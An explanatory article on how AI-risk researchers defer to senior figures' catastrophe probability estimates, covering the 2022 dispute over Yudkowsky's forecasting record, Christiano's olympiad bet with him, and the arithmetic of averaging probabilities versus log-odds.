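# Deference to senior figures and the status cost of disagreeing about AI catastrophe estimates

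## Estimates, deference and the cost of speaking up

People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone or do something comparably bad. Hardly anyone can work out such a number from scratch, so people rely on other people's estimates. This is a form of deference, which means moving one's belief or action towards another person's because that person holds it, beyond what their arguments alone would justify. For example, a student defers if she raises her estimate after hearing that a famous researcher is very worried, without having heard why.

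The people a newcomer might reasonably defer to disagree enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 per cent chance of AI killing the reporter, as The New York Times recounted in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk and governance, gave a "low-to-mid single-digits" percentage for existential risk this century from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). A new researcher who respects both men has to decide how much weight to give each opinion. If her own estimate then differs from her team leader's, she also has to decide whether to say so.

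### What the numbers refer to

A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom) in the field's slang, is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. An example is "a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2050". Removing the date, or replacing "kills everyone" with "takes control", makes it a different claim even though the number is the same. People constantly leave out the date or vary the outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

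Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center, gave two estimates in a single interview, and repeating only one leaves out part of his view. Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20 per cent, and the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at nearer 50-50.

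The people who give these estimates don't claim to have measured anything. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, published in full in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said there is no quantitative model or reference class for AI catastrophe, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. He had also described his figures of two months earlier as personal judgments, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since, called his own number a "wild guess" in Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported.

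They still give numbers, and that September the argument became very public. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, stated a figure for human extinction that Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* later repeated. The best-known figure for researchers at large comes from a 2024 survey of 2,778 of them, which *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) cites. The survey predates the events of 2026 that alarmed Christiano. Some of the individual statements below may also predate them, since for those the table gives only the date of a press report.

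| Who | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not defined further | none given | reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is talking to | none given | some time before September 2025 | The New York Times |
| Paul Christiano | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | none given for this figure | 9 November 2026 | Christiano and Wiblin |
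| Paul Christiano | 4%; 15% | catastrophic loss of control | one year; three years | September 2026 | Infobae |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", not defined further | none given | reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given | reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | September 2026 | Antena 3 |
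| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | ten years | 9 September 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| 2,778 AI researchers | median 5% | "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" | none given | 2024 | Shariatmadari |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number; much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "doom", not defined further | none given | reported September 2026 | Axios |

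Several well-known people have taken a position on AI catastrophe without giving a probability. Nate Soares, president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with him. The title is about what would happen if somebody built superhuman AI, not how likely anybody is to build it. Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton is among the most cited researchers in the field, has also warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, sees serious dangers but no credible route to extinction in the near term, Antena 3 reports.

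The time spans matter more than they look. If Christiano's risk were a steady 4 per cent a year, it would come to about 11.5 per cent over three years. He said 15, which implies roughly 6 per cent in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. Hinton's figure hides a larger shift. In December 2024 he put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 3.5 to 7 per cent per decade. Accepting 10 per cent for a single decade is therefore a rise, even though the headline number looks the same or lower. (How much of a rise is hard to say. The BBC presenter put "greater than 10%" to him, and he agreed that 10 was not unreasonable, which is weaker evidence about his own view than a figure he had volunteered.)

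Survey respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. Both sides of the argument could use this result, since thinking about AI risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Shariatmadari similarly allows that Yudkowsky's certainty might come from monomania or from unusually thorough engagement.

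The older estimates shouldn't be taken as anyone's present view. These include Christiano's figures from 2023 and Garfinkel's single-digit estimate from 2022, which he described at the time as volatile. Yudkowsky is the exception, since his estimate was already near 100 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there.

### Yudkowsky and the events of 2022

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and created LessWrong, the forum where much of this community argues. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else and, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did the most to develop and popularise the concern. Garfinkel had met people who considered Yudkowsky virtually the only person able to think clearly about it. Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, and has often objected to excessive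 deference.

The dispute over how far to defer to him took shape within three months:

- 1 April 2022: Yudkowsky publishes "Death with Dignity", which announces, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy is to die with dignity because humanity will not solve the alignment problem. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, gives the date.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", his list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) will kill everyone.
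- 19 June 2022: Garfinkel publishes his post, which argues from Yudkowsky's forecasting record that nobody should defer to him more than to other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time.
- 19 June 2022: Christiano publishes his own list of agreements and disagreements with "A List of Lethalities".

### How 10 per cent becomes 30

Suppose a researcher called Ines, in her first year, spends some months working out how AI systems acquire goals in training. She concludes that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2050. This is her inside view, which in this community's usage means a view built from one's own model of how AI will go, before adjusting for what others think. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for reasoning from the details of a case instead of from statistics about similar cases.)

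Ines's supervisor puts the same event, by the same year, at 90 per cent. She has read his arguments and they have already had whatever effect on her they are going to have. Still, he has worked on this for fifteen years and she hasn't, so she decides to count his opinion for a quarter and her own for three quarters:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 7.5% + 22.5% = 30%

The 30 per cent is her all-things-considered view, the view she holds after giving weight to other people's opinions. The quarter is her deference weight, the share of influence a person gives to another's opinion when forming a belief or choosing an action. She could also average the logarithms of the odds with the same weights. Her odds of 1 to 9 and her supervisor's 9 to 1 would then combine to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. With either method, her whole move away from 10 per cent is deference. If her supervisor had convinced her with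 a new argument, the move would have been ordinary learning.

Ines learned nothing about AI when she moved from 10 to 30 per cent. If she then says "30 per cent" at lunch, her colleagues can't tell that most of the figure is her supervisor's estimate repeated (22.5 of the 30 points, by the sum above). Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this worry in a comment objecting to Garfinkel's post. He pointed out that people differ in whether they state their personal credences or their all-things-considered ones, and that a community that favours the latter ends up "deferring to people who are deferring to people who…"

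Hinton is a real example, and he adjusted downward. He said in 2024 that he personally put the existential threat above 50 per cent, and that 10 to 20 per cent was his estimate after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. His usual public figure is therefore an all-things-considered view, while Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent looks much more like an inside view. Some of the gap between their figures in the table may come from this difference in reporting, and a newcomer who treats both figures as the same kind of estimate will misjudge how far apart the two men are.

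One answer to how large Ines's deference weight should be is epistemic modesty, the view that people should give their own judgment little more weight than that of equally informed people. If Ines had four colleagues who had read the same papers and thought about them as carefully, this view would have her give her own opinion about a fifth of the total weight. Ngo strongly rejects epistemic modesty, and ended one of his comments by declaring, in the style of Cato on Carthage, that modesty epistemology must be destroyed.

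Another answer is to look at the supervisor's track record, meaning his past predictions, how confident he was in each, and how they turned out. One entry might be that in 2023 he was 80 per cent sure that AI systems would pass a certain exam by 2025, and they did. He is well calibrated if his stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen, so that about eight in ten of the things he calls 80 per cent likely come true. It takes dozens of predictions to check this, and none of them will be about extinction, so Ines would have to assume that if he is well calibrated on other questions, he is also well calibrated on extinction.

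When many people do as Ines did, the result can be an information cascade, in which people copy earlier public opinions and stop revealing their own evidence. Suppose the supervisor at a team meeting says 90 per cent. The next speaker privately thinks 15, but the supervisor's confidence makes her think she has missed something, so she says 70. The third speaker hears two high numbers and also says 70. By Ines's turn, everyone seems to agree, and nobody has mentioned the experiment that made the second speaker think 15. Garfinkel suspected, from anecdotes and an impression rather than measurements, that "deference cascades" of this sort had left some people more frightened than they needed to be. He was most concerned about new members, who may not know how widely views in the field differ.

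Someone can pass on a senior person's view and still let others check the reasoning. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that, after Christiano's Toronto lectures, Hinton said he understood them to mean that a takeover could come within the next 18 months, and that he would pass this on to a group of government leaders that Friday. He named Christiano as the source, so anyone who wants the reasoning can go to the lectures. They also contain qualifications missing from Hinton's summary. Christiano called the risk high within three years, but only "material" for the next six to twelve months.

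### Voice and its price

Ines didn't say "10 per cent" at that meeting because of the status cost, which is the loss of standing, goodwill or opportunity that a person expects from stating a disagreement. She expects her supervisor to conclude that she hasn't understood the problem and to give the next interesting project to someone else. She may be wrong about him, but the expectation is enough to keep her quiet. In another office, where the senior people all say 2 per cent, the same estimate would make her look alarmist. Yudkowsky described this second pressure when he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans "have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". Deference is a touchy subject even when everyone means well, because an argument about how much weight to give somebody's opinion easily turns into an argument about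 that person's rank. Ngo gave this as a reason for writing about deference with particular care, and thought Garfinkel had not been careful enough.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of the choice Ines faces. People who think their organisation is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or state their disagreement from within, which he called voice. Voice takes effort and risks relationships, and how well it works depends on how much influence the speaker already has. There were examples of both in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the company and its rival OpenAI were not acting responsibly. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and wrote on X that Coxon was "correct". Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reported that Christiano joined the board of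 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and said a day later that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Hubinger and Christiano could use voice because they are senior and hard to replace, so their cases are little guide to what somebody in her first year would risk by being similarly candid.

Deference can be reasonable when someone is making their own decisions, but it can also keep their evidence from others. Ines might be right to plan her career around 30 per cent, given how much more her supervisor has seen, and still do her colleagues a disservice by saying 30 when they ask what she has found.

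## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Ines could review her supervisor's old predictions to try to settle how much weight his views deserve. Garfinkel publicly reviewed Yudkowsky's in June 2022. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued that people estimating AI risk shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who has put "a large amount of time" into the subject.

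Garfinkel was comparing Yudkowsky with other experts. Somebody who splits her deference equally among ten serious researchers, Yudkowsky included, is already doing what Garfinkel asked. He also limited the claim to risk estimates. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and thought misaligned AI might plausibly deserve more attention than any other existential risk. (Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, quoted a slightly different wording in the comments, with "a reasonable amount of time" in place of "a large amount". The version that now stands is easier to defend, because it compares Yudkowsky with fewer and more experienced people.)

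Yudkowsky's long experience and his part in originating the arguments give him obvious advantages over these people. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's past predictions show a habit of holding dramatic views too confidently, and that this at least cancels the advantages. He thought it would be better still to give a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who had spent a reasonable time on the question. He warned that this group might lean towards high estimates, presumably because people who think the risk is small have less reason to join it.

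### The six examples

Garfinkel gave six examples and graded them himself.

| What Yudkowsky held | When | Garfinkel's grade | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology arrives by 2010 and by default wipes out humanity | 1999 | fairly clear-cut | wrong |
| His own small team builds an AI that surpasses humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | fairly clear-cut | wrong, and his outer limit of 2020 has passed too |
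| A small team with little computing power makes a sudden leap to superhuman AI | 2008 | somewhat disputable | poor on team size and computing power, open on suddenness |
| The early arguments for AI risk are close to decisive | early 2010s | somewhat disputable | a judgment about arguments |
| "Coherence arguments" strongly support worry about AI | mid-2010s | somewhat disputable | a judgment about arguments, and Garfinkel came to doubt the example |
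| He need not take these misses into account | up to 2022 | somewhat meta | depends on how one reads his essays |

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the nanotechnology essay. He expected machines that could build things atom by atom, guessed that they would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse them. His solution was to build a superintelligent AI first. As Garfinkel understood it, this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and it originally set out to build AGI itself. Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to bring up something so old, but he did so for two reasons. The belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one, that a new technology will soon kill everyone, which he holds with far more confidence than other people do. Yudkowsky had also already thought about the subject a great deal.

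In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his team at the same institute to build an AI that would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was designing a programming language called Flare for this project, and claimed in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. In 2005 he still thought a handful of brilliant people might be able to build such an AI using his latest theory. The 2001 forecast was clearly wrong, because 2020 passed without such an AI. Garfinkel also suggested that Yudkowsky overrated his own technical work, but this criticism is weaker because Garfinkel hadn't evaluated Flare or properly read the two long design papers he mentioned.

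Neither prediction came with a probability. "My own guess" could mean 51 per cent or 95 per cent, so a reader can tell that both predictions were wrong but not how overconfident Yudkowsky was.

The 2008 example comes from a long written debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers with some deep insights write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and it rapidly becomes far more capable than people. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", which roughly means data. Yudkowsky's reasons, as Garfinkel summarised them, were that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system, that a small change in brain architecture separates us from chimpanzees, and that natural selection,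 a simple process, produced the human mind. Garfinkel thought these reasons were far too weak to support such an extreme forecast.

Garfinkel's paraphrase of Yudkowsky's prediction is a good deal more extreme than the quotation in his own footnote. In the main text, he says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred billion billion) in not much more than a week. But the footnote shows that when Hanson raised that number, Yudkowsky wrote that it "doesn't sound right" except for the final stretch after the AI has nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of build-up, then two to six orders of magnitude, then more. Garfinkel replied in the footnote that even ten orders of magnitude would be a very extreme prediction, which is true. He also noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project far removed from modern AI that now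 looks like a dead end, so the other side of the debate made misjudgments too.

No event can show who was right in the examples about early arguments and coherence. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s his probability of doom was "around the 50% range". Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time couldn't support such a high figure, mainly because they assumed a sudden leap in AI ability that nobody had properly justified. He claimed only that Yudkowsky was overconfident about the danger, not that he was wrong about it.

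Coherence arguments start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that someone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as though she were maximising some numerical measure of value. One of these requirements is that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky based the rest of his case on an argument of this type. Shah had objected that the theorem implies very little about how an AI will behave, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising something. For example, a machine that only twitches can be described as maximising twitches. Garfinkel agreed with Shah, but didn't know how many alignment researchers did.

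The complaint that Yudkowsky hadn't acknowledged his misses is the most relevant to his current estimates, because once a forecaster has found and corrected a bias, it is no longer a reason to trust his forecasts less. Yudkowsky had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel, who hadn't read all of Yudkowsky's work, recalled that the retrospective essays were about why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about misaligned AI. He didn't think they dealt with overconfident predictions.

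### What Garfinkel took back and what he kept

Garfinkel gave himself about a 50 per cent chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post, since he was summarising long pieces from memory and Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check it. After the discussion he added a long comment with his second thoughts, the most important of which concerned the thesis. He had claimed that Yudkowsky's misses at least balanced his experience and originality, but had done little to show how to weigh them. He thought it was fair to call this central claim under-supported, and that he should have either defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

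He also explained where the examples had come from, and considered it a significant oversight that he hadn't done so at the start. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and got the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He meant to say this in the post, but realised he couldn't show that these had been Yudkowsky's main beliefs. He kept the examples, dropped the claim and labelled the list "cherry-picked". He had said from the beginning that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

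The label is honest, but it limits what anyone can learn from the list. Suppose a forecaster makes a hundred predictions at 90 per cent and ninety come true, so that he is perfectly calibrated. He still has ten confident misses, and a critic who prints six of them can make him look reckless without writing anything false. Garfinkel's examples can establish that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident. They can't establish how often. Garfinkel thought cherry-picking was normally bad practice, and hoped it was fair for someone who already enjoys a very high level of respect and often draws attention to his own successful predictions. (A LessWrong user called Jotto had published a partly overlapping post a month before, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*.)

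The coherence example was the one he might have removed entirely, because comments by Shah and another reader had made him aware of a more favourable interpretation of Yudkowsky's use of the theorem. He would also have narrowed his point about sudden takeoff (a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). The narrower claim was that very high confidence in sudden takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters hadn't yet addressed many of the possible arguments for slower progress. Some people became noticeably more sympathetic to slow takeoff once those arguments were published.

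Garfinkel still believed that the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Somebody had compared the nanotechnology essay to the silly essays everyone writes in high school. Garfinkel answered that hardly anyone of that age concludes that a technology will probably kill everybody within a decade, founds an organisation to deal with it and spends years working there. A commenter agreed that this was unusual but thought it was to Yudkowsky's credit, since it is worse to hold an alarming belief and do nothing about it. Both can be right, since acting on a belief is admirable and also shows how confident the person was, but Garfinkel was asking only about the confidence.

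Garfinkel still thought that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. For example, someone who considered the covid lab-leak theory when others dismissed it isn't necessarily the most reliable person to ask about it now. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may have been early because they were overconfident. Sceptics who came round have at least shown that they can change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, publicly dismissed AI risk before coming to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of his mistake. Garfinkel would still give pioneers some extra weight, all else being equal.

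Many of Yudkowsky's defenders had pointed to the good he had done by getting people to work on the problem. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's effect on the world had probably been very positive, but he didn't consider this a reason to defer to him. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on the world, but his beliefs would have been just as accurate. One reader made the good point that deciding to publish was itself a judgment about what mattered, and that it turned out well, so the Yudkowsky of the thought experiment would have made one fewer correct judgment.

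### Originality and calibration

Ngo objected most forcefully. He thought Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly false, because Yudkowsky had proved to be "one of the best few thinkers in the world" on a very hard subject. He said other people mostly lack embarrassing old predictions because they never made large claims, largely because they couldn't have produced the early ideas. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" to a new field. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and advised following the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anybody else's while discounting his exact probabilities. He and Shah then argued at length about what that means in practice.

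Ngo also thought that Garfinkel's method wrongly favours people who say little and people who state all-things-considered views. The latter have an advantage because an average of many opinions is usually more accurate than one person's model. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Yudkowsky's inside views are worse calibrated than other people's, or whether he reports his inside views while they report views adjusted towards other people's opinions.

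The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose a researcher thinks up ten new ideas and one of them works. She had given each a 50 per cent chance of working. Her colleague, who had no ideas of his own, had repeated the field's average opinion, which was 10 per cent for each.

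Originator: 0.5² = 0.25 on every idea, so an average of 0.25

Colleague: (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = (0.09 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09

The colleague's forecasts score much better, but the originator supplied the ideas. Ngo is right that a community that listened only to the colleague would run out of them. But anyone estimating the eleventh idea's chance of working should use the colleague's 10 per cent.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but said it was a separate question whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He thought that by 2022 the community had mostly stopped arguing about whether to take AI risk seriously and was instead arguing about whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99 per cent, a question Yudkowsky's originality doesn't obviously help answer.

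Ngo pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he found this more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. The shift counts in Yudkowsky's favour if events and arguments convinced people, but shows only his influence if they deferred to him. Nobody in the thread had a way to tell which had happened.

Other commenters criticized the dates of Garfinkel's examples. One pointed out that the only two persuasive examples come from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they do little to support the impression that he had been overconfident at every stage. This objection succeeds because the later examples are persuasive only to readers who already share Garfinkel's judgment of the arguments.

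Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to defer to on AGI and its risks from about 2004 to 2014, and was still in the top ten afterwards. In later edits, the commenter decided that Bostrom had probably been slightly better and stressed that Yudkowsky had been overconfident all along. The commenter suggested moving towards "we're probably doomed" without adopting "99%". Treating Yudkowsky as one of ten people worth listening to is roughly what Garfinkel wanted, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

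### Christiano's list

In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Christiano responded to "A List of Lethalities" with numbered lists of agreements and disagreements, avoiding the question of Yudkowsky's rank. He agreed, for example, that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He disagreed that people can learn little about alignment from experiments and failures before the first critical attempt. He also expected weaker AI systems to have transformed research or caused a disaster before any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology.

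Ngo recommended reading this instead of Garfinkel's post, and Garfinkel himself thought it was more useful. A reader can accept Yudkowsky's claims about the danger and reject his claims about speed without first deciding how good a forecaster he is. Ngo also considered the length of the list of agreements a testament to Yudkowsky's record.

A newcomer can't check most of the items on Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. Christiano stated them mostly without argument, so a reader who accepts them from the list alone is deferring to him. Garfinkel thought that non-experts do and should rely on a mixture of arguments and deference, and therefore need both posts that argue about AI risk and posts that help them decide whom to defer to.

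### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also tried to find a prediction on which they differed. In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after emailing him, Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16.

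In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky first gave his 16 per cent forecast for an existing challenge whose rules required the developers to publish the AI's code before the contest. He called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to cover only whether the technical capability would exist. Google and OpenAI hadn't released their models, so the same result would have counted against him under the original rule. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later argued about whether a new model could qualify by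 solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

Christiano scored the bet by comparing the probabilities that the two men had given to what happened:

Gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

No gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, and log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

A bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky stood to gain much more than Christiano because both expected no gold, so its absence would have surprised neither of them. Before the contest, the bet could be expected to provide very little information. If the true chance of a gold was 16 per cent, Yudkowsky's expected gain was about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). Christiano called updates of this kind "slow going" and wished he and Yudkowsky had a bigger portfolio of bets.

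Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but he didn't forecast the result well. Their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One commenter in 2022 said 30 per cent, and another believed most people working in deep learning would say more than 16. Christiano admitted this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion. The gold medals are therefore at least as much evidence for ordinary opinion in the field as for Yudkowsky's.

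Christiano had separately put a 4 per cent chance on an AI solving the hardest problem. He thought this was a better test than a medal, since an AI could win gold in a year with problems that happened to suit it. That is roughly what happened in 2025. Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved by then. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano's forecast on it can't be credited to him over Yudkowsky.

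### What has happened to the basement

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario involved a small team, little computing power and a sudden leap. The first two parts look less accurate in 2026 than they did when Garfinkel wrote. The leading systems come from large companies that use enormous computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Google and OpenAI reached the same olympiad score in the same month, whereas a team with a decisive private insight should have been ahead of its rivals. AI also began affecting ordinary people's work long before anyone had built a system that could take over the world.

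It is less clear whether progress was sudden. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, so the step to five added only one. But it came sooner than Christiano, who was defending gradual progress, had expected. He had written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (very rapid) takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. He would raise them somewhat less if the AI failed on the hardest problems, as it did.

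Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens once an AI can improve itself with little human help, and an olympiad can't test that. A commenter defending him under Garfinkel's post thought one could be confident in a hard takeoff based on simple observations, such as how much general intelligence has achieved and how badly human minds work. The commenter also said that Yudkowsky found Christiano's newer arguments for gradual progress obviously invalid. Another reader asked whether, in that case, Yudkowsky had generally managed to convince Christiano.

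High estimates no longer depend on the basement scenario. Christiano never accepted it, and by November 2026 he was calling the chance of an AI takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast as they can. Garfinkel had allowed for this in a footnote, saying that somebody might construct very strong arguments that didn't rely on a sudden takeoff. He objected to how confident Yudkowsky had been before anyone had constructed such arguments, and a better argument made later doesn't resolve that objection.

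### From one bit to extinction

Going from Garfinkel's 5 per cent to Yudkowsky's 99 per cent means moving from odds of 1:19 to 99:1, a factor of 1,881, or nearly 11 bits of evidence. The olympiad supplied one bit, which would raise a 5 per cent estimate only to about 9.5 per cent, even if it counted in full as evidence about extinction.

She shouldn't count the bet in full. Christiano described it as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas. He first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but moved this to a footnote and withdrew it as a recommendation after a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's relative weight by a factor of about 1.05,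 or 0.07 bits. At that rate, making up 11 bits would take more than 150 independent wins, none of them about extinction.

Better bets were hard to find. Yudkowsky named several developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model and a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect only if they settled the bet just before the world ended. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but found no clear-cut disagreement that would resolve in time.

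Forecasts of catastrophe are much easier to score when they have dates. If Yudkowsky had said 99.5 per cent by 2030 and everyone was alive in 2031, he would lose more than seven bits to somebody who had said 5 per cent (log₂ of 0.95 / 0.005). He gave no date, so a safe year doesn't lower his score by any definite amount. Christiano did give dates in September 2026, but his probabilities are too low to test quickly. If a year passes without a catastrophic loss of control, he will lose about 0.04 bits for having said 4 per cent, compared with somebody who said 1 per cent.

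## How much weight one pessimist's estimate should get

Suppose Ines has read Garfinkel and his critics and decides to give Yudkowsky's estimate some weight. Her combined estimate will depend on the weight she picks and on how she averages the estimates.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

Let p₁ be the pessimist's probability, p₂ the probability everyone else gives to the same event by the same date, and w the pessimist's deference weight, between 0 and 1. The simplest rule is the weighted average of probabilities, which Ines used for her supervisor:

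p = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Her alternative was to average log-odds, the logarithms of the odds p / (1 − p):

log(p / (1 − p)) = w × log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + (1 − w) × log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

If the pessimist says 99 per cent, everyone else says 5, and both get equal weight, the answers are far apart:

Probabilities: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.52, or 52%

Log-odds: odds of √(99 × 1/19) ≈ 2.28, or about 70%

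With a tenth of the weight on the pessimist, the log-odds answer is the lower one:

Probabilities: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.144, or about 14%

Log-odds: odds of 99^0.1 × (1/19)^0.9 ≈ 0.112, or about 10%

Ines would get the same 14 and 10 per cent from ten equally weighted experts, if one said 99 per cent and nine said 5. The choice of rule hardly matters when everyone's estimate is moderate, and matters a great deal when somebody's is extreme:

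| Pessimist | Everyone else | Weight on the pessimist | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | half | 30% | 29% |
| 99% | 5% | half | 52% | 70% |
| 99.99% | 5% | half | 52% | 96% |
| 99% | 5% | a tenth | 14% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | a tenth | 10% | 0.3% |

This happens because odds have no upper limit, whereas probabilities stop at 100 per cent. Going from 50 to 51 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.04, while going from 99 to 99.99 per cent, which is also about one percentage point, multiplies them by 101. When Ines averages probabilities, somebody with a tenth of the weight can't move her by more than ten percentage points. If he says 99 per cent, her average is at least 9.9 per cent, even if everyone else thinks the risk is zero. When she averages log-odds, his influence has no such limit, and if he says exactly 100 per cent, her average becomes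 100 per cent however little weight he has.

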